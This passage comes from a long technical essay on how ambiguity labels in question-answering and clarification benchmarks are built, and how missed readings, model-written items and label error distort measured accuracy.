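In ambiguity detection, if annotators miss a question's only alternative reading, the whole question is labelled clear, and a model that correctly flags it as ambiguous is marked as raising a false alarm. Suppose a test has 500 questions labelled ambiguous and 500 labelled clear, but 50 of the clear ones really have a second reading. A perfect detector would flag 550 questions. Its measured precision would be 500/550, or 91 per cent, and its apparent false alarm rate would be 10 per cent. A detector that missed those 50 questions but made no other mistakes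 would have a measured precision of 100 per cent.

Min and colleagues showed how much additional reference answers can raise a model's measured accuracy. The test questions in the older open-domain dataset have answers from up to five annotators, with an average of 1.8 different answers per question. The researchers scored the same outputs from four models twice, first accepting only the first recorded answer and then accepting any recorded answer. Their own model's accuracy rose from 31.1 to 42.2 per cent, and the other three gained between about 9 and 12 percentage points. On the development questions, which had an average of only 1.2 answers, their model gained just 3.2 points, from 38.8 to 42.0 per cent. Some of the additional answers are different wordings or levels of detail, so the gain isn't due to ambiguity alone.

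## Readings that are possible but not intended

Searching longer can help fill an incomplete gold set, but it also turns up readings that nobody has in mind. One AmbigNQ question is "Who did the artwork for pink floyd's wall?" An earlier annotator answered Gerald Scarfe, who drew it. The gold set that Min and colleagues published gives Scarfe for the album cover and adds Peter Biziou, the cinematographer of the 1982 film. Wikipedia supports both answers, but it is hard to imagine anyone using "artwork" to ask about a cinematographer.

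A reading is possible if the words allow it, plausible if a reasonable person could understand the words that way in the situation given, and intended if the person asking had it in mind. The Biziou reading is possible, barely plausible and almost never intended. Plausibility is evidence of intention but doesn't prove it, since a film student might have meant the cinematographer.

### "Equally plausible" and "as many as possible"

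Min and colleagues define their task as finding a set of distinct, equally plausible answers, so a second answer counts only if it is as plausible as the first. The annotation they describe has a lower bar, since workers try to find as many plausible answers as they can. For most questions, workers ran several searches and opened several Wikipedia pages. A search for as many answers as possible finds Biziou, whom the word "equally" would exclude.

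The same problem arises with "Who did [song]?", where a famous performer is arguably a likelier answer than a little-known writer. The question is ambiguous only if a less likely but still plausible answer also counts.

In four of the 15 cases where their best model gave just one of several gold answers, Min and colleagues thought that answer was arguably the most likely, and they used this example to explain why. By their judgement, then, about a quarter of these gold sets contain answers that are not equally plausible. With only 15 cases, the true share could be from about 8 to 55 per cent.

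Other gold sets clearly contain rival answers. "Who played kelly on the drew carey show?" has four, because the sitcom had four characters called Kelly or Kellie. The model named one actress and scored an F1 of 0.40, while the earlier annotator had named another. Someone who asks this has presumably seen one of the four on screen and means that one, even if they don't know the others exist.

Huang and colleagues point out that the First World War "broke out" in both a political and a military sense. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914 and began shelling Belgrade within about a day. Neither reading is obviously more likely, so the question of when the war broke out arguably meets AmbigNQ's definition of ambiguity. But most people who ask it have probably never chosen between the two readings, so there is no intended one for a model to recover, and either date would satisfy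 nearly everyone.

The question about the song has an intended reading and a remote one, but the gold set gives them equal weight. The readings of the question about the war may well be equally plausible, but the asker doesn't intend either one in particular. A model that gives a single answer loses the same marks on both questions, though neither answer would bother many users.

### Should remote readings count?

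An unlikely reading is worth listing mainly because somebody may mean it. A reading that only 5 per cent of askers intend can be the normal one within a particular group. If one in twenty people who ask when the football season starts is British, association football is a rare reading overall but the one that nearly all the British askers intend.

In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had models converse with a simulated user who wanted one particular reading of a question. A recurring error was to fall back on the best-known reading, such as the American version of something when the user wanted the British one, or a film when the user wanted a radio programme. These replies would have counted as correct under a gold set that contained only the best-known reading.

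A rare reading can also be worth considering when a mistake would be serious. If two medicines have similar names, a pharmacist has good reason to check which one a doctor meant, even when one is far more common.

The main reason not to count remote readings is that almost every sentence would become ambiguous. A question containing five words with two dictionary meanings each has 2⁵, or 32, combinations of meanings, without counting any ambiguity in its grammar. Most of these combinations are absurd but still possible. If 98 per cent of a benchmark's items were ambiguous on these grounds, a program that labelled every item ambiguous would be 98 per cent accurate without being able to distinguish ambiguous items from unambiguous ones.

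*AmbiStory* (Gehring and Roth, 2025) includes an example of a reading that is possible but remote. Annotators read a story containing the sentence "The blankets in the hotel were pretty lousy" and rated how plausible each meaning of "lousy" was, from 1 to 5. They all gave "very bad" a 5 and "infested with lice" a 2 or 3. Judging by their comments, people often don't consider a rare meaning plausible unless something else in the story supports it. It would be tiresome for a model to ask about lice every time a guest made this complaint, although a hotel manager who received it might want to check.

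The objection is decisive against a yes-or-no label that counts every possible reading. It is much weaker against a label that records how likely each reading is, because that label can include an unlikely reading with a small weight.

### Weighting readings by entropy

Suppose that researchers knew what share of askers intended each reading. Entropy, which Nie and colleagues used to measure the spread of annotators' labels, can summarise those shares in a single number. If reading *i* has share *pᵢ*, then

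H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

measured in bits. For shares of 0.95 and 0.05,

H = 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 ≈ 0.29 bits.

The effective number of readings, 2^H, is the number of equally common readings that would produce an entropy of H.

| Shares of askers | Entropy in bits | Effective number of readings | Yes-or-no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | Clear |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.29 | 1.22 | Ambiguous |
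| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.72 | 1.65 | Ambiguous |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | Ambiguous |

The second question is closer to the clear one than to the evenly divided one, but the yes-or-no label groups it with the evenly divided one. If a reading needed a minimum share to count, such as 10 per cent, the second question would be labelled clear, but a question whose second reading had a share of 11 per cent would still be labelled ambiguous.

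This matters when researchers use the label to test measures of uncertainty, as several studies have done with *AmbigQA*. One of them, *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026), counts a question as ambiguous if the dataset lists more than one plausible reading, then tests whether a method gives such questions higher uncertainty scores than clear ones. Suppose one method gives the second and fourth questions in the table scores of 0.29 and 1.00, and another gives both 0.60. If every clear question scores below 0.29, both methods separate the two groups perfectly, even though only the first distinguishes a remote reading from a serious alternative. If some clear questions score 0.40 because the model is unsure of the facts, the first method does worse on the test because it ranks the second question below them, although its low score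 correctly reflects how remote the other reading is.

### When a clarifying question is worth its cost

Even perfect weights would not settle whether an assistant should ask what a person meant, because that also depends on the cost of a mistake. Let *p* be the share of askers who intend the likeliest reading, *L* the cost of answering the wrong reading, and *c* the cost of a clarifying question. Assume that the person's reply always resolves the ambiguity. Then asking is cheaper than answering at once if

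(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

Take a clarifying question that costs the person 10 seconds. The shares and the other costs below are invented too.

| Request | Share of the likelier reading | Cost of a mistake | Expected cost of answering at once | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the Harry Potter film come out? | 0.95 | 60 seconds | 3 seconds | Answer |
| Which Kelly, if there were only two? | 0.50 | 60 seconds | 30 seconds | Ask |
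| Book me a flight to San José (California or Costa Rica) | 0.95 | 5 hours | 15 minutes | Ask |
| What sport did Clay Matthews play? | 0.50 | None | None | Answer |

"Ambiguous" and "should be clarified" are different labels, and one can't be used in place of the other. The film question and the flight request have the same shares and entropy, but only the flight request is worth a clarifying question. The Clay Matthews question is evenly divided but needs no clarification, since father and son both played American football. An assistant may also need to ask about a request that has only one reading, such as "Order me a taxi home" when it doesn't have the address.

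Entropy can even rank questions in the wrong order for deciding whether to ask for clarification. Suppose one question has two readings with shares of 0.80 and 0.20. Its entropy is 0.72 bits, and the assistant's best guess is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Another question has one reading at 0.85 and three at 0.05 each. Its entropy is higher, at 0.85 bits, but the best guess is wrong only 15 per cent of the time. If a mistake wastes 60 seconds and asking takes 10, guessing loses an average of 12 seconds on the first question and 9 on the second, so asking is worthwhile only for the first.

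A third option is to give both answers. Reading a second date might take two seconds, which is less than the time a user would lose on average if given only the cinema date. Min and colleagues designed their task to produce an immediate, complete answer, with a rewritten question for each reading, instead of a longer exchange with the user. They did not intend their labels to show when a system should ask for clarification, though later researchers have used them that way. Listing every answer doesn't work for a flight booking, where the assistant has to choose one.

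Dutta and colleagues measured the trade-off between asking the user questions and making assumptions. They took 1,142 ambiguous questions from *AmbigQA* and held a separate conversation for each listed reading, 3,649 in all. The simulated user corrected any wrong assumption and answered any relevant question. They called a conversation clean if the model made no wrong assumption and asked no repeated or irrelevant question. The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, averaged per conversation.

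| Instruction to the model | Turns | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Ask if the question is ambiguous | 4.20 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Prompt revised to avoid earlier mistakes | 2.10 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

Telling the model to ask questions reduced its wrong assumptions by about two-thirds but more than doubled the length of the conversations, and final accuracy fell slightly, from 63.5 to 59.8 per cent. The revised prompt did better, although Dutta and colleagues wrote it after studying mistakes on the same three benchmarks they used for testing, so it may help less elsewhere.

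The low rate for the model without instructions is weak evidence about how well it guesses what people mean. The simulated users intend every listed reading equally often, so a model that always answers with a single reading, without asking, can match at most one user per question. At most 1,142 of its 3,649 conversations could be clean, or 31.3 per cent. GPT-5.4's rate of 31.8 per cent is almost exactly what a model would get by nearly always choosing a listed reading and hardly ever asking for clarification. The same behaviour would satisfy 95 per cent of real users if that many meant the reading it chose.

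Testing every reading equally is a sensible way to find out whether a model can serve unusual users. But it can't show how often a model should ask for clarification, because that depends on how common those users are. Dutta and colleagues say they didn't set out to imitate real users. They also acknowledge that some questions have too many readings to list, and that deciding which ones people commonly intend is partly subjective.

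### Do people ask about ambiguous references?

If ambiguity labels identified the points where clarification is needed, people in conversation should ask more questions at those points. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, tested this on typed conversations between pairs of people playing a version of the video game Minecraft. One player, the architect, can see a target structure of coloured blocks but can't touch anything. The other, the builder, can't see the target and has to place blocks by following the architect's instructions.

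Madge and colleagues combined two sets of annotations that other researchers had made of the conversations, which let them check whether builders asked about the ambiguous expressions. For the first set, experts had marked what each referring expression in 100 conversations could refer to, including cases with two or more candidates. For the second, a separate team had marked every clarification question and the remark it was about.

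Builders almost never asked about the references that the experts had marked as ambiguous. There were 40 of these, 24 to something in the conversation and 16 to something in the block world, and Madge and colleagues found only one that was even close to the subject of a later clarification question. Players asked 182 clarification questions in the 100 conversations, about 3.1 per cent of utterances. At that rate, 40 remarks chosen at random would attract about one question, so the ambiguous references drew no more questions than anything else. The sample is small, however, and one case in 40 is compatible with a true rate as high as 13 per cent.

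Many of the ambiguous references didn't need clarifying. When an architect says "that's perfect", "that" could mean the last block, the last few blocks or the whole structure, but the builder's next move is the same in each case. As with the Clay Matthews question, misreading the remark has no consequences.

Some of the others did cause trouble. In one conversation, the architect told the builder to place a block on each side of "the previous one". The builder chose the wrong block, the architect replied "not the one you just placed", and the builder had to redo the work. In another, "the same thing on the other side" led to extensive revisions. So an ambiguity wasn't necessarily harmless just because the builder didn't ask about it. We can't tell from the conversations whether the builder missed the second reading or noticed it and guessed because blocks are easy to move.

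The questions builders did ask were mostly about missing information, such as how to orient two orange blocks or what colour to use. Builders also asked 218 confirmation questions, such as "like that?", often after acting. This is a reasonable strategy when mistakes do little harm, since the architect needs to step in only if something is wrong. In tasks where mistakes can be serious, such as surgery, people might ask much more often before acting.

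Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, asked a relevant question about five of the 16 ambiguous references to the block world, while the human builders asked about none. For "on top of the red end", it asked which of two ends the architect meant. But its prompt required it to include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear or ambiguous, whereas the human builders chose for themselves whether to ask. The comparison therefore doesn't show that models are more sensitive to ambiguity. It does suggest that a benchmark that treats every marked ambiguity as a reason to ask could penalise a model for behaving as people do.

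### Graded labels and whose judgement they record

Some datasets replace the yes-or-no label with a graded one, using weights that can come from readers, annotators or word frequencies in text. None of these is the same as what askers intend.

Gehring and Roth's weights come from readers' ratings. They took pairs of meanings from a collection of puns and asked crowdworkers to write sentences in which both meanings were plausible, such as one in which a couple run out of fruit and go "out for a date". GPT-4o wrote three sentences to introduce each story. Two other workers each wrote an ending that favoured a different meaning, and a third version had no ending. At least five people then rated each meaning in each version from 1 (inconceivable) to 5 (certain), giving more than 19,000 ratings.

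Context had a substantial effect, as changing the ending shifted a meaning's average rating by a mean of 1.18 points. Agreement was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.506). About half of all ratings were 1 or 5, and only 15 per cent were 3, which suggests that most people prefer one meaning and seldom see two as equally good. Much of the disagreement arose because some people chose an extreme rating where others chose a middle one.

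Each annotator judged one meaning without seeing the alternative, and most gave "drooling" a 5 both for letting saliva run and for being envious. The ratings therefore don't measure the share of readers who would choose each meaning. Because they aren't probabilities that add up to 1, researchers can't calculate the entropy of the readings from them without further assumptions.

SemEval, a series of language processing competitions, used these stories for Task 5 of its 2026 round. Its organisers argue that the usual assumption of one correct meaning doesn't always hold. *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026), which describes one team's entry, explains the task's two scores. One is the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely a system's ranking of the items matches their ranking by average human rating. The other is the proportion of predictions that fall within one standard deviation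 of the average human rating, or within one point if the standard deviation is less than one point.

The second score is lenient on the items that divide people most. If five ratings are 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5, their average is 3.4 and their standard deviation is about 2, so a prediction of 2, 3, 4 or 5 counts as correct. In Gehring and Roth's tests, a program that always predicted 4 was right 56 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the models they tried, reached 82 per cent, and they estimated the human limit at 89 per cent. The correlation uses only the average, so it does not distinguish five ratings of 3 from a split of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5.

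None of these ratings estimates what an asker intends, because the stories have no asker. But the workers who wrote the endings were each assigned a meaning to favour, which is close to an intended reading. Comparing that meaning with the ratings would show how often readers recover what a writer intended.

The Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) competitions weight each label by the share of annotators who chose it, and systems predict those shares. The 2023 round covered hate speech, misogyny and abusive language. It scored predictions by cross-entropy, which penalises a system for giving a low probability to a label that many annotators chose. If annotators divide evenly between two labels, predicting 0.50 for each gives a cross-entropy of 1 bit, the lowest possible for that item, while predicting 0.95 and 0.05 gives about 2.20 bits.

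This scoring keeps the information that a yes-or-no label discards, but the shares describe annotators' opinions of the text. Two annotators may understand a post in the same way and still disagree about whether it is abusive. Even if annotators were choosing between readings of a search query, the shares would show only how annotators understood it. The people who typed the query may have meant something else, since they may differ from annotators in age, country and what they were doing just before.

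Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, built a weighted version of *AmbigQA* called AmbigQA*. They weighted each correct answer by how often it appears in text together with the question's key terms. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they counted 188 appearances for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives weights of 0.67 and 0.33. The entropy is 0.63 in the natural-log units they use, or 0.91 bits.

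These weights come from how often writers mention each answer rather than from human judgment. That frequency depends on fame, on the choice of texts and on how much there is to say. The weights may sometimes resemble askers' intentions, as when a famous singer appears beside a song title more often than its writer does. But text accumulates over decades, while people often ask about current events. When Google users asked how many sacks Clay Matthews "has" in his career, the younger Clay Matthews was still playing, and his father of the same name had retired in the 1990s. Most of them probably meant the son, however many articles mention the father.

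The princess question shows a more basic difference. Anyone who asks for the name of one princess will accept either name, so it makes no sense to ask which one they meant. Tomov and colleagues deliberately study questions like this, which have several correct answers that clarification wouldn't narrow down. So although AmbigQA* shares its source with AmbigNQ, it measures something else.

The weights suit the purpose Tomov and colleagues had in mind, which was to separate a model's ignorance from a real variety of answers. They divide cross-entropy into two parts:

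cross-entropy = entropy of the true shares + the model's error.

In the example above, the 2.20 bits consist of 1 bit of real variety and 1.20 bits of error. The model's prediction alone isn't enough to determine this split. A model that gives two answers a probability of 0.50 each has no error if the true shares are equal, but it has an error of 1 bit if only one answer is correct. Methods that estimate this error from a model's predictions performed close to chance on the weighted questions. Researchers need an outside source for the true shares, and the result depends on which source they choose.

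*Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses two such sources in one set of experiments. For restaurant reviews and hateful posts, it calculates ambiguity as the entropy of annotators' labels. For MAQA*, the companion to AmbigQA*, it applies the same formula to word counts. Half a bit of entropy means that annotators disagreed about a review or post, but for a MAQA* question it means that writers mentioned several answers, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

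To estimate what askers intend, researchers would have to ask them. A search service could show people every listed answer to the question they had just typed and record which one they wanted, with an option for those who had no preference. A hundred people per question would be enough to distinguish an even split between readings from a case where few people intend one of them, though if five of the hundred chose a reading, its true share could still be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent. Researchers can't do this for AmbigNQ because its questions come from past, anonymous Google searches.

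## Labels produced by editing questions or by language models

One way to avoid an open-ended search for a question's possible readings is to create the ambiguity deliberately. Researchers remove information from a clear question, or build a database in which one question has two different answers, and label the result ambiguous by construction. A researcher who edits a clear question knows what it meant before the edit, whereas one who works from anonymous searches doesn't know what the question meant. Another shortcut is to have a language model write, filter or label the items while people check some or all of the results.

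### When an edit doesn't create ambiguity

ClearVQA, a 2025 dataset, consists of questions about images. Each item began as a clear question with a short answer. A language model then removed part of the question or made part of it vaguer, and wrote a clarifying question. The dataset treats the edited question as ambiguous.

In *AMBISTEER*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a classifier on ClearVQA to decide when a model should ask for clarification, but they found that many of the questions weren't ambiguous once you saw the image. A master's student in computational linguistics then relabelled all 1,928 distinct questions in the part of the dataset where the edit was meant to leave it unclear which person or thing the question is about.

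| Student's label | Example | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | What color is her hair? | 995 | 51.6% |
| Not ambiguous | What is written on his hat? | 633 | 32.8% |
| Uncertain | What is sticking out from the side? | 114 | 5.9% |
| Poor quality | Who was responsible for this toy version? | 186 | 9.6% |

All of these questions should have been ambiguous, but only about half were. Counting every uncertain question as ambiguous raises the share to 57.5 per cent.

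Deleting a detail from a question about an image makes the question ambiguous only if the shorter version fits something in the image besides the original target. Suppose an edit shortens "What is written on the hat of the man by the fence?" to "What is written on his hat?" The short question is ambiguous if the picture shows three men in printed hats, but if it shows only one, the question is as clear as before, because the words "by the fence" were never needed to identify him.

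The percentages are based on one person's judgement, so they don't show how often a second annotator would agree. (Riedler and colleagues report a κ of 0.93, but for deciding whether a model's reply contains a clarifying question.) The student also saw the original question and its answer, which could have biased the labels in either direction. Knowing that the question was about the man by the fence makes him seem the obvious person to ask about, but the phrase "by the fence" also suggests that there are other men in the picture.

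Even so, the student would have to be wrong very often for the original labels to be accurate. For 80 per cent of the questions to be ambiguous, the student must have missed the ambiguity in about 547 of the 933 questions in the other three categories. Riedler and colleagues suspect the opposite error, that some of the 995 questions the student judged ambiguous may not be.

The failed edits served as useful clear examples because they went through the same editing as the ambiguous questions. A classifier given only the words of each question scored 59.2 per cent, where guessing would score 50. The same kind of classifier scored 83.7 per cent on AQuA, another set of questions about images, so the wording alone seems to reveal many of AQuA's labels. A benchmark that compares edited questions with their unedited originals runs the same risk, because a program could score well by treating any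 bare pronoun as a sign of ambiguity.

### Building a database around two readings

AMBROSIA (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) avoids ClearVQA's problem by designing the context along with the question. Its 1,277 ambiguous questions are requests for information from a database, which a model must translate into SQL, the standard database query language. A question counts as ambiguous if it corresponds to at least two SQL queries that return different results from the supplied database.

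One database lists gyms and their classes. "What activities does each gym offer?" could mean each gym's own list or the classes that all the gyms share. A query for shared classes would return nothing if there were none, so the design requires at least one, in this case yoga.

OpenChat, a small open language model, helped make the databases by filling in templates with concepts and relations, such as gyms, classes and a class that every gym offers. Saparina and Lapata checked its 1,883 suggestions by hand and kept 881. The model then wrote the commands to create and fill the databases, and 846 databases remained after further filtering. For most of the questions, a program generated two queries from a template and ran them to confirm that both returned results and that the results differed. Crowdworkers who knew SQL then wrote the ambiguous question and a clear version of each reading.

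Running the queries shows that the two readings of the gym question have different answers in this database, so the context doesn't remove the ambiguity if there is one. But the queries can't show whether people understand the question in both ways. Most people who ask what activities each gym offers presumably want a list for each gym. To test this, researchers would need to ask people who hadn't seen the two readings what they took the question to mean.

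On questions of this type for which Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, produced at least one correct query, 83.5 per cent of its predictions treated each gym separately. For questions such as "Show the writers and editors on a work-for-hire", it applied the condition to both groups, rather than only to the editors, 98.2 per cent of the time. Saparina and Lapata call this a bias towards one type of reading, but it could also be a fair guess at what most people mean. We can't tell which without data on human readers.

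The design also partly determines the number of readings. The templates allow exactly two for questions like the ones about gyms and writers, so any third reading is missing from the gold set. Another 414 questions resemble "Who issued CD Special?", where the answer could be a bank, one of its branches or both. Saparina and Lapata call these questions vague, though by the definitions used here they are underspecified. The CD Special question would probably count as clear in QuireQA, because a single reply can name the bank and the branch without contradiction.

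### Testing whether the missing information matters

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, judge an edit by its effect on what a model does. They work with AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, splits a task's instructions into separate pieces of information. It gives each piece a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how critical it is and another for how easily an agent could guess it. The priority for removal is

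criticality × (1 − guessability),

so a critical detail that nobody could guess scores 1, and one that anybody could guess scores 0. The pipeline deletes one or two pieces, and agents attempt the shortened task several times. The table shows the results for 233 shortened versions of 13 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates work at a software firm.

| Class | What happened in the trials | Versions |
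|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every attempt failed | 146 |
| Divergent | Some attempts succeeded, and the results varied | 54 |
| Benign | Every attempt reached the same successful result | 15 |
| New task | Every attempt reached the same result, which failed the original test but satisfied the shortened instructions | 18 |

The "new task" class contains edits that leave a clear request. Deleting the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34", for example, leaves a complete instruction to find all users. In the benign class, the agent recovers the missing detail by itself, perhaps by listing the files in a folder, much as a viewer recovers it from the picture in ClearVQA. Together these two classes make up 14 per cent of the edits. That is well below the 33 per cent of ClearVQA questions that stayed clear, but the comparison isn't fair, because LHAW's edits favour details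 that are hard to guess.

The trials give a practical reason to care about a label and don't depend on anyone's intuition about language. However, an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to the missing information. With the full instructions, each of the five models tested completed only seven to nine of the 13 tasks, even with three attempts at each. If success means completing the whole task, a shortened version of a task that is too hard for the agents will count as outcome-critical whatever the edit removed.

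LHAW's other two sources are less exposed to this problem because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that all their reference models had completed at least once. On one of them, a set of tool-use tasks called MCP-Atlas, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed every task with full instructions and 47 per cent with shortened ones. When it could also ask a simulated user questions about the shortened instructions, it completed 78 per cent, which is good evidence that missing information caused many of the failures. On TheAgentCompany, being able to ask questions raised the same model's success rate only from 31.8 to 38.9 per cent.

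Chance can also affect the labels. An agent that completes a shortened task 30 per cent of the time will fail three attempts in a row about 34 per cent of the time (0.7³), so a divergent version can easily look outcome-critical after so few attempts. The labels depend on which agents took part, since an agent that guesses better could change a label from outcome-critical to benign.

Most importantly, the trials detect missing information, not multiple readings. A task can be outcome-critical because the agent lacks a file name, even if everyone would understand the instructions the same way. Pu and colleagues say they set aside requests with several valid interpretations. They also leave for future work a comparison of their labels with ambiguity that people have identified.

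### Language models as filters and writers

A language model can label existing questions, as Huang and colleagues' classifier did, or screen out doubtful ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CONDAMBIGQA*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to screen questions from ASQA because they thought many "ambiguous" questions in earlier datasets had answers that didn't differ meaningfully. They kept 200 questions but don't say how many they screened, so it is hard to know how strict the screening was.

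GPT-4o only had to recognise an ambiguity that someone else had described, because the prompt included ASQA's paragraph setting out the answers people had already found. Like the earlier checks that started from AmbigNQ's ambiguous questions, the screen could remove a false "ambiguous" label but not correct a false "clear" one.

GPT-4o also drafted the gold sets. Li and colleagues retrieved 20 Wikipedia passages for each question, and the model used them to write a list of conditions, each with an answer and citations. A condition is an assumption that picks out one answer. For "Where is the TV show *The Ranch* located?", one condition is about where the show is set (a fictional town in Colorado), and another is about where it was filmed (mostly at a studio in Burbank, California).

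Reviewers then corrected the drafts, which took five to seven minutes per question instead of the 15 to 20 needed to annotate a complex question by hand. They were asked to check that the passages supported the conditions, that the answers matched their sources, and that the list covered the main readings in the passages. The last check addresses missing readings only if they appear in the 20 passages.

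Li and colleagues argue that starting from a model's draft keeps the annotators' own biases out of the labels. But reviewers then think first about what is in the draft, and they can miss its mistakes. In the example they publish in full, the question is how long a game of *Rainbow Six Siege* lasts. According to the gold answer, seasonal events can make matches longer, but the passages printed beside it mention only that such events exist.

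Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) had language models write most of the items in *ClarifyMT-Bench*. They gave the models a type of ambiguity and asked for user requests that display it, each with a clarifying question and an explanation. GPT-5 wrote 45 per cent of the items, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 wrote about a quarter each, and the remaining 5 per cent came from CLAMBER, which draws on older datasets. There were 1,020 requests in total, 85 for each of 12 types of ambiguity. The researchers then used replies from simulated users to turn each request into six short conversations.

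Every opening request is supposed to be ambiguous, so the correct first move is always to ask a question. This rule is hard to defend for some requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked first on 97.6 per cent of requests with an unclear goal, such as "Help me write a report", but on only 27.1 per cent of those with an unclear scope, such as "Tell me about quantum computing." Nobody can write a report without knowing its topic, but a short overview would suit many people who ask about quantum computing. The low score on scope may therefore reflect reasonable judgement rather than a failure to notice that the requests were open.

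Two annotators reviewed every request and removed any that were incoherent, ungrammatical or wrongly categorised. On a tenth of the items, they agreed on whether to keep or remove an item 86 per cent of the time (κ = 0.598). If both removed items at the same rate, these figures imply that each rejected around 22 per cent of the models' output.

### Ambiguity that the labelling model misses

Using a language model to select and label questions for a test of language models is partly circular. If the labelling model fails to detect that a question is ambiguous, the test omits the question or includes it with the label "clear". The benchmark then measures how well other models detect the ambiguities that the first model could detect.

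In a hypothetical case, the labelling model identifies 700 of 1,000 ambiguous questions, and only those 700 go into the benchmark. Model A, unlike model B, is closely related to the labelling model.

| | Recognises among the 700 included | Recognises among the 300 left out | Benchmark score | Score on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 650 | 50 | 93% | 70% |
| Model B | 600 | 150 | 86% | 75% |

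Both models look better than they are, and the weaker one comes out ahead.

People miss readings too, but a particular concern with a labelling model is that it may miss the same readings as the models under test. This is plausible for related models, because models learn from much of the same text and developers sometimes train one model on another's output. However, the overlap is inferred, and neither of these two benchmarks shows how large it is.

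Some evidence suggests that the circularity is far from complete. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 together wrote about half of ClarifyMT-Bench, yet GPT-4.1 made the correct choice on 77.7 per cent of the opening requests and DeepSeek-V3 on 64.7 per cent, ranking sixth and ninth out of ten models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote none of the items, came first with 89.4 per cent. On CondAmbigQA, GPT-4o did better than the smaller models at stating conditions, but so did GLM-4-Plus, which had no part in drafting the gold sets.

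These results are evidence against the simple idea that a model does better on items it wrote. A model that can write an ambiguous request when told to won't necessarily ask for clarification when it receives one. But the results don't address the problem of omitted questions, because a benchmark score only measures performance on the items included. GPT-4.1 could do badly on the items it wrote and still miss other ambiguities that would have lowered its score further if they had been included.

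### What the validators saw

Having people check the items limits labeling errors, but how much depends on what the reviewers were shown.

In ClarifyMT-Bench, the annotators saw each request together with its clarifying question. A person who reads "Tell me about quantum computing" alone may see nothing to clarify, but is more likely to accept that it is ambiguous after reading "Are you looking for a high-level overview or something more technical?" CondAmbigQA's reviewers likewise worked from GPT-4o's list of readings, and CLAMBER's experts and AmbiEnt's crowdworkers also started from suggestions. These reviewers, experts and crowdworkers may have accepted some suggestions too readily.

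This kind of review is best at catching nonsense, grammatical errors and readings that the words can't support. It is less reliable at catching readings that are possible but unlikely, since the reviewer has just seen an argument for them. It can't recover ambiguous questions that the model rejected or didn't generate, because those never reach a reviewer.

In a stronger check, reviewers would first see the items without the model's suggestions, mixed with clear items, and write down any readings they notice. They would then see the suggestions and say which ones they accept. The difference between the two rounds would indicate how much the label depends on the suggestion.

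Reviewers should also see a random sample of the questions the model rejected. Li and colleagues could have done this with the ASQA questions that GPT-4o screened out. If reviewers found no ambiguous questions in a sample of 100, the true share among all rejected questions would probably be below about 3 per cent. If they found 20, the filter would be discarding many of the questions the benchmark needed. When a model writes the items itself, there are no rejected questions to sample, so researchers would have to compare its output with ambiguous requests collected from real users.

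## How label error changes a benchmark score

Reviewers can use an estimate of how many labels are wrong to work out how much those labels affect a model's score. The simplest case is ambiguity detection, where both the label and the model's answer are either "ambiguous" or "clear". Let *a* be the model's true accuracy and *e* the label error rate, the share of labels that are wrong by the dataset's own definition. Assume for now that every item has one correct label, that errors are equally common in both classes, and that the model is no more likely to make a mistake where the label is wrong than where it is right.

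The model gets a point whenever its output matches the label. Both are right on a share *a*(1 − *e*) of the items. Both are wrong on a share (1 − *a*)*e*, and these also match, because with only two options there is only one wrong answer. The observed accuracy *s* is therefore

*s* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

If the model is right 90 per cent of the time and 15 per cent of the labels are wrong, the score is 0.765 + 0.015 = 0.78. A perfect model would score 0.85.

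Solving for *a* gives

*a* = (*s* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*),

which recovers the true accuracy in the example: 0.63 / 0.70 = 0.90. The result depends heavily on the estimate of *e*. For a score of 78 per cent:

| Assumed label error rate | Implied true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 81% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 15% | 90% |
| 20% | 97% |
| 22% | 100% |

A label error rate above 22 per cent would imply an accuracy above 100 per cent, so either the estimate or one of the assumptions must be wrong. The correction also magnifies sampling error. On 200 items, a score of 78 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and dividing by 0.70 widens this to about 8.

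Under these assumptions, label error multiplies the accuracy gap between two models by 1 − 2*e*. When *e* is 0.15, a 10-point difference in true accuracy shrinks to 7 points on the benchmark. The better model still scores higher unless random variation reverses the order.

### Errors in only one class

When annotators overlook readings, the only label errors that result are ambiguous items labelled "clear", so correctly flagging one of these items counts as a false alarm. If 20 per cent of the items labelled "clear" are really ambiguous, a perfect detector has an apparent false alarm rate of 20 per cent.

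For an imperfect detector, let *r* be the share of ambiguous items it flags, *f* the share of clear items it flags, and *c* the share of the "clear" class that is really ambiguous. Its measured false alarm rate is

(1 − *c*)*f* + *cr*.

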